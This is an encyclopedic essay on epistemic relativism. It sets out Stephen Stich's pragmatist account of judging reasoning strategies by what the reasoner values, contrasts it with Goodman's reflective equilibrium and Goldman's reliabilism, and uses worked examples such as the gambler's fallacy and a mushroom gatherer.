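# Epistemic relativism in the pragmatic tradition and why its critics find it abhorrent

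## What it means to make good reasoning relative

Epistemic relativism is a family of views in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. On these views, how people should form and revise their beliefs can depend on who they are. Most philosophers have thought instead that there is one good way to reason, or at most a small cluster of similar ways, and that it is good for everybody. The American philosopher Stephen Stich (1990) argued against them in *The Fragmentation of Reason*. He took from the pragmatic tradition the idea that reasoning is a tool, and he concluded that different ways of reasoning can be best for different people. Many philosophers find relativism abhorrent, but Stich held that their abhorrence is ill founded.

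In this debate, a reasoning strategy is any way of forming and revising beliefs, whether or not the person using it could describe it. Stich also uses the terms "cognitive systems" and "cognitive processes" to mean much the same thing.

### Describing reasoning and judging it

A man playing craps might grow more confident that the next throw will be a seven each time the dice show something else. That describes how he reasons, and a psychologist could test the description by asking him for odds after every throw. Calling his reasoning a mistake is a judgment about whether he reasons well. He has committed the gambler's fallacy, because two fair dice can fall in 36 ways, six of which add up to seven, so the chance of a seven is one in six on every throw, no matter how many throws have passed without one.

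Stich (1988), in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, thinks it likely that many people who reason this way would stand by the principle even if someone spelled it out and gave them time to reflect. Some could cite Henry Coppée's 1874 logic textbook, which taught that when a face has failed to appear in very many throws, its chances of coming up grow stronger and stronger. So a complete description of the player might include the rule he follows, the rule he would endorse on reflection and the book he learned it from, without settling whether he reasons well.

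Samuels, Stich and Faucher (1999), in *Reason and Rationality*, distinguish the descriptive project of finding out how people reason, the normative project of working out how they should reason, and the evaluative project of judging how well their reasoning meets that standard. In the dice player's case, the normative project is so easy that one hardly notices doing it. Relativism is a view about the normative project, in particular about how much one has to know about the reasoner to complete it.

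Pluralism about reasoning can likewise be a claim about what people do or about what they ought to do. Stich's *Cognitive pluralism*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates the two. Descriptive cognitive pluralism is the empirical claim that different people, or people in different cultures, form and revise beliefs in significantly different ways. Descriptive monism is the opposing claim that everybody uses more or less the same processes. The difference between them is a matter of degree. Monists accept that some people are quicker than others, and that two people with the same puzzle may try different approaches first. Pluralism requires more than this: some people's beliefs must change according to substantially different principles.

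Normative cognitive pluralism is the claim that there is no single system of reasoning people ought to use, because several very different systems may all be equally good.

In his companion entry *Epistemic relativism*, Stich defines epistemic relativism as a kind of normative pluralism. An account of good reasoning is relativistic if its assessments of a system of reasoning depend on facts about the person or group using it. On such an account, the question of whether one system is better than another is incomplete until we specify for whom.

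Suppose the man from the craps table moves to a card game in which the dealer deals from a single pack without putting cards back. His habit of expecting whatever has not turned up for a while now helps him. The chance that the first card is an ace is 4 in 52, about 8 per cent. If half the pack has gone by without an ace, the chance that the next card is one is 4 in 26, about 15 per cent. Reliabilists judge reasoning by how well it produces true beliefs and avoids false ones, so they will rate the same habit worse at craps and better at cards. For this sort of reason Stich counts reliabilism as relativistic in his sense, although reliabilists themselves seldom stress the point. A critic can answer that a single rule, to find out whether one outcome affects the next, covers both games and is good for everybody. Much of the dispute over whether such variation should be called relativism depends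 on that answer.

A pluralist need not be a relativist. Given the same questions, a bold system of reasoning might yield 80 true beliefs and 30 false ones, while a cautious system, which more often leaves a question open, yields 60 true and 10 false. If systems are judged by their surplus of true beliefs over false ones, the two tie at 50. If they would tie for every user, then anyone may use either, and facts about the user make no difference. Stich leaves room for this non-relativist pluralism when he notes that on some accounts different systems are equally good for everyone.

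His two entries differ slightly on what relativism requires. In one, an account is relativistic if it entails that different systems are good for different people. In the other, its assessments need only be sensitive to facts about the user, and it "may then turn out" that the best systems differ. Under this weaker definition, a relativist could find that the same system is best for everyone. The weaker definition seems preferable, since whether people's situations differ enough to matter is an empirical question that a definition should not settle.

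Descriptive pluralism has often led people to normative pluralism. Stich thinks that much of the support for normative pluralism among social scientists came from the discovery, or supposed discovery, that other peoples reason differently, together with a reluctance to judge other cultures negatively. But many social scientists looked at the same reports and concluded that the reasoning of pre-modern peoples was primitive or "pre-logical". Their view is consistent, because people can reason differently without reasoning equally well. The dice player and a statistician, for example, reason differently about dice, and one of them is wrong. Normative pluralism doesn't require descriptive pluralism either, because everyone alive might reason alike while some untried method was just as good.

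People do conflate these claims, as the reputation of the French anthropologist Lucien Lévy-Bruhl shows. He held that "primitive" cultures did not accept laws of logic such as non-contradiction. Stich lists him as a classic defender of descriptive pluralism and normative monism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* calls him the standard bearer of relativism about logic, though he can hardly have been both. Late in life he abandoned the theory as "simplistic and rather crude".

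Descriptive pluralism does make the normative question harder to ignore. Stich compares reasoning with language, suggesting that children may pick up some of their rules of inference from the people around them, much as they pick up a grammar. The variety of languages troubles nobody, because one is about as good as another and the one to use is the one your neighbours speak. Few people are willing to say the same about reasoning. Yet if we cannot say what makes our way of reasoning better than another, our using it begins to look like an accident of history, just like our speaking English rather than Spanish.

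### Two views under one name

Many philosophers who write about epistemic relativism mean something stronger than Stich does. They mean standard relativism, the view that the standards for judging reasoning are themselves valid only relative to a person, a culture or a system, with none of them privileged. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism* sets out, in three parts, a formulation by the philosopher Paul Boghossian, a leading critic of the view. First, there are no absolute facts about which belief a given piece of information justifies. Second, when someone says that the evidence justifies a belief, the most that can be true is that it does so according to the epistemic system the speaker accepts. Third, there are many fundamentally different epistemic systems, and no facts make any one of them more correct than the rest. Crispin Wright objects to the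 second part of this definition. He thinks a relativist may hold that the plain claim "the evidence justifies this belief" is itself true, but only relatively so.

A famous case from anthropology shows how far this is from Stich's relativism. E. E. Evans-Pritchard reported that the Azande, an African people, believed they could identify a witch by examining the contents of his intestine, and that witchhood passes down the male line. Members of an Azande clan are related through the male line, so if one is proven a witch, the whole clan must be witches. By Evans-Pritchard's account, the Azande saw the sense of this argument but did not accept its conclusion.

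A normative monist will probably call that an error and stop there. A relativist in Stich's sense must also consider what this way of reasoning does for the Azande in their circumstances, and might then recommend that they keep it or change it. The philosopher Peter Winch, whose treatment of the case became a classic of the "rationality wars" of the 1960s and 1970s, rejected the terms of the inquiry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that it makes no sense to speak of a universal standard of rationality, and that outsiders are in no position to call the Azande illogical.

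A relativist of Stich's kind can apply one criterion to everybody and find that it favors different ways of reasoning for different people. Samuels and colleagues note that a reliabilist can likewise maintain that the goal of reasoning is always true belief, while allowing that the rules that achieve it for one kind of creature may not achieve it for another. The standard relativist holds instead that the criteria themselves differ and that none is better than the others. In *Three Kinds of Relativism*, Boghossian uses the intentionally oxymoronic label "absolutist relativism" for views that base relativism on a few absolute principles. Epistemic absolutism is the view that at least some standards of good reasoning hold for everyone, whatever their goals or culture. It contradicts standard relativism, but it is far less clear whether it contradicts Stich's view.

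Philosophers and their readers often confuse the two views, partly because they share a name. Stich remarked on the "bewildering variety" of ways in which people use the term. *Epistemic relativism* (Tanesini, 2017), a later entry with the same title as Stich's in the same encyclopedia, describes the normative form of relativism as the view that epistemic standards govern the intellectual lives of some groups and not others. That is much closer to Winch's view than to Stich's. An argument that refutes one view can leave the other intact, so a refutation of "epistemic relativism" is of little use until the reader knows which view its author had in mind.

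Whether people actually hold different standards is a separate question. Stich calls the claim that concepts like our "justified" and "rational" vary significantly from culture to culture "evaluative-concept pluralism". He reports one suggestive study, by Barry Hallen and J. O. Sodipo, of the Yoruba of West Africa. They found no Yoruba distinction that matches ours between knowledge and merely true belief. The Yoruba word *mo*, which dictionaries translate as "knowledge", covers only what a person has witnessed, so it excludes most scientific knowledge. Stich warns that such evidence is hard to find and interpret. Even if Hallen and Sodipo are right, a standard relativist still has to argue that nothing makes one set of concepts better than the other.

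### Tools and what they are for

The pragmatic tradition judges beliefs and reasoning by what they do for the people who have them. Charles Sanders Peirce, William James and John Dewey gave it its classic form, and some later pragmatists, such as Richard Rorty, reject the label of relativist. The tradition opposes the view that reasoning well is simply a matter of following the right rules, such as those one might draw from logic. Samuels and colleagues call that view "deontology" and use "consequentialism" for the rival view that good reasoning is reasoning likely to attain certain goals. Rules still matter to a consequentialist, but as means to those goals. Reliabilists are consequentialists whose goal is true belief. Stich's pragmatism replaces true belief with whatever the reasoner happens to value, which makes it relativist because people value different things.

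His argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of value. A thing has intrinsic value for someone who wants it for itself, and instrumental value if it helps to bring about something else they want. The man at the craps table wants money for what he can do with it, but he probably has no further reason for wanting his children to be well. In a review of Stich's book, Miriam Solomon mentions health, happiness and the welfare of one's children as goals Stich counts as intrinsically valued. The same thing can have both kinds of value, and people can differ over which kind it has. One person may prize rational thinking because he expects it to lead to truth or happiness, while another prizes it for itself.

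The distinction matters because the two kinds of value call for different kinds of argument. If someone values a way of reasoning as a means, Stich points out, we can investigate whether it achieves what they want. There is little room for debate if they value it for itself. It therefore matters how people value true belief. It might be a goal common to all reasoners if everyone wanted it for its own sake, but if people want it only as a means, other means may sometimes serve them better.

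### Why the question became pressing

Until the 1970s, philosophers could treat bad reasoning as rather exceptional. Then Amos Tversky, Daniel Kahneman and other psychologists began to report that capable people, under no special pressure, make systematic errors on a wide range of problems. In one experiment, 85 per cent of a group of graduate students trained in statistics made an elementary mistake about probability. Many researchers saw "bleak implications" for the rationality of ordinary people, a phrase from Richard Nisbett and Eugene Borgida (1975) that Samuels, Stich and Bishop quote in *Ending the Rationality Wars*.

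To say that someone reasons badly, though, one needs a standard, and the psychologists mostly took theirs from logic, probability theory and decision theory. Samuels and colleagues give reasons to doubt that one can derive the standard directly from those theories. The axioms of probability are truths about probability, not instructions about what to believe. The problem is easier to see with logic. Suppose a woman believes that every shop in town is shut today, and notices that this entails that the bakery is shut. If she can see customers walking out of the bakery with bread, she should not conclude that it is shut. As Gilbert Harman and Alvin Goldman argued, it may be more sensible to give up the belief she started from, and logic alone does not determine which belief to give up.

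In *The Fragmentation of Reason*, a short précis of two chapters of his book, Stich (1991) traces his interest in the subject to these experiments. Reading them naturally prompts a wish to help people reason better. We then have to ask both the empirical question of which interventions would change how people think and the normative question of which changes would be desirable. Nobody can say that a statistics course has improved its students' reasoning without some view on the normative question. In *Evaluating Cognitive Strategies*, a reply to critics, Stich (1991) says he had in mind decisions about how to educate children, restructure intellectual institutions and reform one's own habits of thought.

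### The positions and where they part

Four positions recur in the debate. Stich's epistemic pragmatism is the view that the better reasoning strategy is the one more likely to bring about what the relevant person intrinsically values. His absolutist critics hold that reasoning should be judged by something common to all reasoners, which many of these critics take to be truth. Pragmatists who follow Peirce, James and Dewey also judge ways of thinking by their results, but deny that this makes them relativists. Standard relativists hold that norms of reasoning have authority only within a particular framework, and that there is no neutral standpoint from which to rank frameworks.

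Relativists and their critics disagree about whether it is relativism to say that good reasoning varies with a person's goals and surroundings if the test of good reasoning stays the same. They disagree about whether true belief is worth wanting, either for itself or for what it brings. Critics also charge that relativists cannot argue for their view without relying on standards they say do not exist. This charge seems more threatening to the standard relativist than to Stich. The two sides also disagree about whether people do in fact reason in deeply different ways. If they do not, Stich's relativism could still hold, since it concerns which strategies would be best for people and not which ones they have, but the question of which strategy to use would be somewhat less urgent.

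## Stich's pragmatism: reasoning judged by what the reasoner values

For some years Stich was drawn to an account of good reasoning that goes back to the American philosopher Nelson Goodman, who held roughly that a way of reasoning is good if it passes the tests we ourselves use to judge reasoning. Stich came to think that no version of this account worked, and that even a working version would be of little use to most people. He replaced it with his pragmatism.

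### Goodman's virtuous circle

Goodman was trying to answer a question raised by David Hume. Bread has nourished us so far, so we infer that it will nourish us tomorrow. But we can suppose without contradiction that tomorrow's loaf will be poisonous, so what justifies the inference? Goodman proposed that we first ask what a justification would look like. It cannot be a guarantee, because good inductive reasoning, which goes from observed cases to unobserved ones, sometimes leads to a false conclusion.

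Nelson Goodman took deduction as his model. In *Fact, Fiction and Forecast* he argued that we justify a particular deduction by showing that it follows valid rules, and that we justify the rules by showing that they agree with the deductions we make and accept. He admitted that this looks circular but thought the circle a virtuous one, because we change a rule if it leads to an inference we cannot accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change.

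Suppose a woman accepts the rule that whatever is true of every part of a thing is true of the whole. She then notices that every player in an orchestra weighs less than a grand piano, so her rule implies that the whole orchestra does too. She drops the rule. Later she sees a wet street and concludes that it must have rained, since rain always makes streets wet. A friend points out that the same pattern would let her conclude that her cat is a dog, since dogs have four legs and so does the cat. This time she keeps the rule that forbids the pattern and withdraws her conclusion about the rain. When her rules and her judgments about particular inferences no longer conflict, she has reached what John Rawls, who carried the idea over into ethics, named reflective equilibrium.

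Goodman thought the same held for induction, which would answer Hume. We follow certain rules when we infer that bread will nourish us, and those rules are in reflective equilibrium with our practice.

In *Is Man a Rational Animal?*, Stich takes Goodman to be claiming that "justified", applied to a rule of inference, means being in reflective equilibrium. On a more cautious reading, reflective equilibrium is only good evidence that a rule is justified. Stich objects that Goodman's theory would then be oddly incomplete, since it would give a test without explaining what the test was for. He adds that it does not much matter to him whether Goodman held the view, because his target is the view itself.

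### The gambler who passes the test

In *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* (1980), Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett asked which rules would pass Goodman's test, starting with the gambler's fallacy. The craps player's rule fits his practice, and they see no reason to think he would disown it if someone spelled it out for him, since Henry Coppée endorsed it in his logic textbook. If Goodman is right about justification, the craps player's inferences are justified.

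They give other examples. In one, a mother and father are each taller than about 95 per cent of people of their sex, and people are asked how tall their children will be on average. Most answer that the children will be about as exceptional as their parents. In fact the children will on average be closer to ordinary height, because height is only partly inherited and exceptional parents usually owe some of their height to factors they do not pass on. In another, 581 of 664 patients who had a treatment recovered, as did 287 of 328 who went without it. Both rates are exactly 87.5 per cent, so the figures give no reason to think that the treatment has any effect. Many people who see such figures point to the 581 and conclude that it works.

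This evidence is only partly experimental. In the height and treatment experiments, psychologists asked people about the principle behind their answers, and people stood by principles that were wrong. For other cases, Stich and Nisbett admit that they rely on anecdote and on guesses about what more careful studies would find. Nobody had taken a large group of people through the whole process of mutual adjustment and recorded where they ended up. But Stich has a second argument that does not depend on such a study. If Goodman's account tells us what "justified" means, it must hold in every possible case, just as every possible triangle has three sides. It is surely possible for the gambler's fallacy to be in reflective equilibrium for somebody. Since we would not call that person's inferences justified, Goodman's account of the word is wrong.

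A defender of Goodman can answer that the player has not reflected enough. If asked whether earlier throws can affect the dice, he will probably see his mistake. Stich and Nisbett agree that this often works, but they also tried to persuade a few people who had rejected the fallacy to accept it. They argued that a fair coin must land heads and tails about equally often in the long run, so a long run of heads must be followed by an excess of tails. Some of their subjects began to waver, and Stich and Nisbett stopped there for moral reasons. The argument is fallacious because later tosses dilute the run and do not have to cancel it. If ten heads in a row are followed by 500 heads in a thousand tosses, the proportion of heads falls to 510 in 1,010, or 50.5 per cent, without any excess of tails. An undergraduate who hears the argument from a professor may not spot that. If the outcome of reflection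 depends on who is guiding it, more reflection will not reliably get rid of bad rules.

L. Jonathan Cohen defended human reasoning on grounds close to Goodman's. Stich (1985) explains in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* that Cohen held that we build our theory of how people should reason from their intuitions about particular inferences. Psychologists must build their theory of people's underlying ability to reason from the same intuitions, so the two theories must agree. On this view, ordinary people make mistakes only in the way that fluent speakers make slips of the tongue. Stich replies that the comparison with language works against Cohen. A Frenchman and a Korean have different linguistic abilities and correspondingly different intuitions. If reasoning abilities also vary, Cohen's method will produce several theories of good reasoning, with no way to choose among them.

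Cohen could say that each theory is right for the people whose intuitions it fits. Stich rejected this in 1985 as even less palatable than relativism in ethics. He thought that if a person's underlying ability leads him to make a stupid inference, the ability is stupid too, at least in that respect. Stich later became a relativist himself, but of a different kind. On Cohen's method, a way of reasoning would be good for someone because it seems right to him, while on Stich's later account it can seem right to him and still serve him badly.

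One could also accept that the gambler's fallacy is justified for people who are in reflective equilibrium about it. Stich and Nisbett found this bizarre. They argued that the theory was supposed to capture what we mean by "justified", and that practically nobody uses the word that way. This is a fair reply to Goodman, but it assumes that a theory of justification should match ordinary usage, and Stich later gave up that assumption.

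### Two attempts to repair the account

One repair is wide reflective equilibrium, in which a person's rules of inference must fit not only her judgments about particular inferences but also her views on psychology, metaphysics and so on. The idea has some basis in past arguments about logic, since the intuitionists in mathematics seem to have rejected some classical rules of inference because of their views about knowledge. Counterexamples to this version are harder to find, but Stich thinks that is only because it is so hard to tell what anybody would believe after thinking through her whole philosophy. Someone could still do all this and keep a ridiculous rule. Stich suspects that wide equilibrium may even make this more likely, because plenty of people are deeply attached to outlandish philosophical views.

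Stich and Nisbett themselves proposed the other repair, which changes whose equilibrium counts. Educated people defer to experts on whether a painting is authentic and why an airliner crashed, and can do the same with inference. The craps player's rule is in equilibrium for him but not for people who understand probability, so this proposal correctly treats his inferences as unjustified.

Stich and Nisbett themselves saw a difficulty with defining "justified" as "in equilibrium for the experts". Under that definition, someone who said, "The experts reject this principle, but I've thought it through and they're wrong," would be contradicting herself. She may be foolish, but her claim is consistent. They therefore suggested that to call a rule justified is to say that it accords with the reflective practice of the people the speaker thinks appropriate. This allows her to disagree with the experts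 without contradiction, but they accepted that some disputes about justification would then have no rational resolution and would depend on things like social power and historical accident.

Stich later abandoned this account as well. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman had pointed out that a group might take a charismatic but mad guru as its expert, and we would not want to say that his followers reason well when they adopt his rules. Even a community of real experts could come to endorse absurd rules under the influence of ideology or drugs. We could stipulate that the experts are the people whose inferences are justified, but then we would need to know what justification is before we could identify them.

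These failures do not show that every such account must fail. A philosopher could reply that we must use some procedure to decide whether an inference is justified, and that we need only describe it correctly. Stich himself once thought this, but he came to suspect that the project rests on optimistic guesses about psychology. Perhaps people don't all mean the same thing by "justified". Or perhaps we judge new cases by their likeness to a few familiar examples, which vary from one occasion to the next, so that justified inferences have no one property in common. He admitted that he had no compelling evidence for this, but his main argument would apply even if the project succeeded.

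### Why care what our concepts approve?

Stich uses "analytic epistemology" for any attempt to settle which reasoning is good by analysing our ordinary concepts of justification or rationality. His examples include Goodman's account, as he reads it, and Alvin Goldman's theory in *Epistemology and Cognition*, although Goldman's idea of good reasoning is quite different. Goldman looks for a set of rules that permit or forbid beliefs, and then for a criterion for when such a set is right. He chooses among criteria by how well the judgments they lead to match our intuitions about particular cases. A philosopher who thinks that justified beliefs are those that cohere with one another can reject Goldman's criterion but accept his way of testing it.

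Stich imagines a culture whose members reason very differently from us and also have a different concept for evaluating reasoning. Each culture's reasoning does well by its own concept, which doesn't help us decide whether to reason as they do. We began with the worry that we reason as we do only because of where we grew up. Our concept of justification came from the same place, so judging our reasoning by that concept doesn't settle the worry.

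Goldman objected that this argument depends on cultures really having different concepts of evaluation. Stich answered that he used other cultures to make the problem vivid, and that his point would stand if no other culture had ever existed. His argument rests on our concepts being idiosyncratic, meaning that many alternatives are possible, whether or not anyone uses them, and that ours are special only because we have them.

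Goldman holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a psychological process that produces a high enough proportion of true beliefs. That proportion depends on where the process operates. Goldman chose "normal worlds", meaning possible worlds in which our most general beliefs about reality are true, because he thought they best fitted our intuitions. He could instead have chosen the actual world, or set the required proportion a little higher or lower. Each choice gives a slightly different concept of justification, and Stich calls one of these alternatives JUSTIFIED*. He imagines a genie who offers to alter our minds so that we have either more justified beliefs or more JUSTIFIED* ones, and says he would not know how to choose.

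The argument has a gap, because something can be worth wanting for its own sake even if we have the concept of it by accident. Parents know they would have loved other children if they had had them, and they do not love their own any less. Stich doesn't really claim that the accident rules this out. He predicts that most people will stop caring about justification for its own sake once they see how accidental the concept is. This is a psychological claim, and he offers no evidence for it beyond his own reaction and his expectation that readers will share it.

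Stich thinks we can sensibly ask whether we should have justified beliefs. Some philosophers, in a tradition he tentatively traces to Wittgenstein, would object that justification must stop somewhere, and that anyone who seriously asks this question has failed to understand the words in it. Stich agrees that justification must stop somewhere, but he doesn't think it has to stop here. People care about many other things that reasoning affects. They want to be happy, to predict and control nature, and often to have true beliefs. They can sensibly ask whether justified beliefs help with any of these.

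Goldman's analysis ties justification to truth, so a person who wants true beliefs has a reason to care whether her beliefs are justified in Goldman's sense. Stich points out that this reason comes from her wish for truth. If Goldman were wrong about what "justified" means, she would keep looking for true beliefs and lose interest in the word.

### Salmon, Strawson and why one should be reasonable

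Stich describes his argument as a generalization of one that Wesley Salmon, among others, had made about induction. P. F. Strawson had argued in *Introduction to Logical Theory* (1952) that it makes no sense to ask whether induction as a whole is reasonable. Being reasonable means proportioning one's beliefs to the evidence, so calling a belief reasonable already applies inductive standards to it. We can ask whether a particular inference is reasonable, just as we can ask whether a particular act is legal, but asking whether induction is reasonable is like asking whether the law as a whole is legal.

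Salmon (1957), in *Should We Attempt to Justify Induction?*, replied that Strawson had confused two senses of "reasonable". He took the distinction from Herbert Feigl. We validate an inference by showing that it follows from rules we already accept, and we vindicate a method by showing that it is well suited to some end. If being reasonable means using methods that serve our ends, then it is clear why we should be reasonable, because we already want our ends. If it means following the accepted rules of induction, we can still ask why we should follow them, and pointing out that people call this "reasonable" does not answer the question.

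Salmon thought that philosophers should try to vindicate induction, and he defended Hans Reichenbach's strategy for doing so. One cannot prove that induction will succeed, but one may be able to prove that it will succeed if any method does. Suppose that a clairvoyant could reliably foretell the future. Someone who used induction would notice that the clairvoyant's predictions kept coming true, and would start to rely on them. Salmon argued that nobody had given a good reason to stop trying to vindicate induction, though he did not claim that anyone had worked the strategy out adequately.

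In *Vindicating Strawson*, Hutcheson (1985) argues that Salmon overlooked much of what Strawson had written. Strawson distinguished whether induction will keep working, which depends on what the world is like, from whether it is rational, which doesn't. If the world became chaotic tomorrow, inductive predictions would fail, but it would still be rational to expect further chaos, given the evidence. Strawson also argued that we would need inductive evidence to know that some other method of prediction was successful. Hutcheson extends this to argue that if any method succeeds, induction does. Since Salmon wanted to prove just that, Hutcheson concludes that the disagreement was basically verbal.

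Hutcheson makes a good case that Strawson had more to say than his critics allowed. But the argument he builds from Strawson's ideas gives people a reason to use induction because they want to make successful predictions. That reason does not depend on the claim that proportioning belief to evidence is rational by definition. That claim alone would leave Salmon's question open, which is enough for Stich's argument.

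Although Salmon wrote of methods suited to "our ends", he judged induction by the aim of reaching true conclusions and correct predictions, and he did not treat that aim as varying between inquirers. Stich instead allows the ends to be whatever people value.

Stich therefore concedes that he has no argument that would move someone who values rationality for its own sake, as others value happiness. He calls such a person an "epistemic xenophobe". If she meets someone from another culture who prizes a different quality in reasoning for its own sake, Stich thinks the two will have little to say to each other. His account even implies that a way of reasoning that gives her more justified beliefs is to that extent better for her, because she values such beliefs intrinsically. But he denies that other people have any reason to share her preference.

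### The positive account

Stich sets out his own view in the last chapter of *The Fragmentation of Reason*. In the central passage, which Labinaz (2016) quotes in *Questioning Stephen Stich's Epistemic Pragmatism*, Stich says that we should prefer the strategy most likely to bring about what is valued for its own sake by the person whose interests matter for the purpose of the comparison. He does not simply substitute truth for justification, because he also argues that true belief is not worth wanting for itself.

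The wording allows the relevant person to be someone other than the reasoner. When a woman wonders whether to change her own habits of thought, her values count. But suppose a patient is choosing between a doctor who seldom orders tests and one who orders them at the slightest doubt. The evaluation is meant to get the patient well, so it is natural to judge the doctors' reasoning by the patient's values. The hospital's accountant might use the same criterion for a different purpose and prefer the other doctor. We therefore have to say why we want to compare ways of reasoning before we can compare them.

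Our purposes also determine what we should compare a strategy with. Criticizing people for failing to check every new belief against all their old ones would be pointless, since nobody could do it. Stich suggests that when we ask whether people reason well, we may want to know whether their way of reasoning is at least as good as any feasible alternative. What counts as feasible depends on what we might do with the answer, which William James would have called the question's "cash value". A method that takes a year to learn is a feasible alternative if we are deciding what schools should teach, but not if we are advising a juror who must vote this afternoon. Stich concludes that before criticizing someone's reasoning, we should be sure that another feasible strategy would better achieve what matters.

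The craps player fails this test, so Stich's view does not treat all reasoning as equally good. Casinos usually pay four to one on a bet that the next throw will be a seven. Since the chance is one in six, the player loses on average a sixth of whatever he stakes. Suppose he raises his bet from 6 dollars to 60 because a seven seems overdue. His expected loss on the throw rises from 1 dollar to 10. He wants the money, and he could feasibly reason better, since a short conversation about whether earlier throws affect the dice may be enough to teach him how. Stich can therefore say that he reasons badly without appealing to the concept of justification. If the player were betting matchsticks for fun, his reasoning would be just as fallacious, but he would have much less reason to change it.

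Circumstances matter as well as values. Stich and Nisbett note that something like the gambler's reasoning works well for someone waiting for a lift, who can reasonably expect that the longer she has waited, the more likely it is to arrive in the next few seconds. They wonder whether the fallacy comes from applying this sort of reasoning where it does not belong. Animals make similar mistakes. In his 1985 paper, Stich describes a toad that can learn from a single encounter to avoid a noxious kind of millipede, but that will keep swallowing metal pellets rolled past it until it can hardly move. Presumably, eating small moving things works well for toads outside such experiments.

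The same paper shows why a strategy that is often wrong may be better than one that is usually right. John Garcia and his colleagues gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour and then made them ill with radiation. After one such experience, the rats avoided the flavour, and other researchers found that rats did so even when the radiation came twelve hours after the meal. Stich supposes, for the sake of argument, that most illness in wild rats has nothing to do with unusual food. If so, a rat that behaves as if the last strange thing it ate made it ill will usually be mistaken. It will miss some good meals but avoid the occasional poison, and natural selection could easily favour it over a rat that is right more often.

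### The mushroom gatherer

It helps to write the view as a formula. Let s be a reasoning strategy, e the environment in which someone uses it, and o any of the outcomes it might have. Let u(o) be the value that the relevant person places on an outcome. Then the value of the strategy for that person in that environment is

V(s, u, e) = Σₒ P(o | s, e) × u(o)

To evaluate a reasoning strategy, we take each possible outcome, multiply its probability by its value to the person using the strategy, and add up the results. One strategy is better than another for that person in that environment if its total is higher.

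Suppose a woman finds 100 mushrooms, of which 10 are poisonous. Strategy A leads her to reject 8 of the poisonous ones and 3 of the safe ones, so she judges 95 of the 100 correctly. Strategy B is much more suspicious. It leads her to reject all 10 poisonous mushrooms, but also 40 safe ones, so she is right about only 60. Eating a safe mushroom is worth 1 to her, leaving a mushroom is worth nothing, and eating a poisonous one costs her c. With A she eats 87 safe mushrooms and 2 poisonous ones, which is worth 87 − 2c. With B she eats 50 safe ones, which is worth 50. (Dividing by 100 gives the value per mushroom, as in the formula, and makes no difference to the ranking.)

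If the poison could do her serious harm, c might be 100. Strategy A then scores −113, and she should use B, although it is wrong four times in ten. If the worst she can expect is a mild stomach ache, c might be 5, and A is better, scoring 77 against B's 50. The two strategies are equally good when 87 − 2c = 50, or c = 18.5.

The environment matters in the same way. If she picks in a wood that has only the 90 safe mushrooms, A scores 87 and B scores 50, whatever she thinks about poison. If half the mushrooms are poisonous and the strategies recognize each kind as well as before, A would lead her to eat about 48 safe mushrooms and 10 poisonous ones in every hundred. B would then be better for her even if the poison caused only a stomach ache.

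| Mushrooms | Cost of eating a poisonous one (c) | Value of A | Value of B | Better strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 safe, 10 poisonous | 100 | −113 | 50 | B |
| 90 safe, 10 poisonous | 5 | 77 | 50 | A |
| 90 safe, none poisonous | any | 87 | 50 | A |
| 50 safe, 50 poisonous | 5 | −1.7 | 27.8 | B |

The best strategy changes with the gatherer's values and with where she is picking, yet each ranking in the table is a plain fact. A man who isn't afraid of poison and a woman who is can both work out that A is better for him and B is better for her. Neither would be right to claim that their own strategy is best for everybody.

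One might object that the example confuses believing with deciding. Suppose A's user eats everything B's user eats, plus 39 doubtful mushrooms, of which 37 are safe and 2 are poisonous. A sensible gatherer could set these 39 aside and believe, correctly, that about one in twenty is poisonous. She would eat them if 37 is more than 2c, which again means c is below 18.5. People with different values would then choose differently, but they could all hold the same accurate beliefs and have reached them in the same way.

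This is a good objection to the idea that people with different values always need different ways of forming beliefs. But it relies on a third strategy, which requires the gatherer to sort mushrooms into three piles and know the odds for each. If she can do that, Stich's account would recommend it. If she can only learn to tell "poisonous" from "safe", as is probably true of most people, she has to build her caution into the judgment itself. So whether the objection succeeds depends on what is feasible for the reasoner.

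The formula is much harder to apply outside such simple examples. It assumes that we can measure everything a person values on a single scale, whereas Stich says only that it is "no easy task" to compare things people value intrinsically. Solomon calls his remarks about the positive theory sketchy. She also points out that people may be no better at pursuing happiness than at pursuing truth, since some experimental evidence shows that they misjudge how much they will value things in the future. People may therefore be bad at telling which strategies are best for them, even when only their own happiness is at stake, though this does not refute a theory about which strategies those are.

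Labinaz has a similar worry. He asks how we are to decide which strategy is best when two people face the same problem with different goals. Stich can easily answer that no single strategy has to be best for both of them. Labinaz also doubts that we can trace how far someone's way of reasoning contributes to something like a fulfilling life. This doubt is harder to answer, because although the mushroom gatherer can count her meals and stomach aches, nobody has kept such a count for a habit like doubting what one's friends say.

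## The critics' position: good reasoning answers to something common to all

If reasoning had the same aim for everybody, a habit like doubting what one's friends say would be much easier to judge. A woman could write down a hundred things her friends had told her, note which ones she believed, and check later how many of those beliefs were true, without knowing how the habit had affected her happiness. Alvin Goldman worked out a view of this kind in great detail. Other critics of relativism, including Paul Boghossian, Harvey Siegel and L. Jonathan Cohen, say less about how to measure reasoning and more about what people lose without common standards.

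### Rules, and what makes them right

In *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), Goldman holds that a belief is justified when the right rules permit it, whether or not anyone knows or consults those rules. Comparing Goldman with Stich in *Em que devemos acreditar*, Miguens (2003) explains that the rules spell out what we mean when we say that someone is entitled to a belief, and that they cannot be instructions because we don't decide what to believe about things we plainly see.

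Anyone can make up a system of rules, such as one that counts whatever people come to believe on a Tuesday as justified. Goldman therefore needs a "criterion of rightness", a condition that separates the right systems from the others. The condition has to be factual, and it cannot use words like "justified" or "evidence", because it is meant to explain them. A parallel in ethics is the view that a system of moral rules is right if and only if God decreed it. This would explain what makes moral rules right without using moral words.

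Goldman considered several candidates for the right rules. One was the rules that follow from logic and probability theory, but those theories contain nothing about when to trust one's eyes or memory. Another was the rules that some community accepts, such as the scientists in one's field or one's peers. Miguens connects the community proposals with Ludwig Wittgenstein, Thomas Kuhn and Richard Rorty. Goldman objected that the community might be wrong. He also doubted that coherence among a person's beliefs was a strong enough requirement, and false beliefs can fit together very well.

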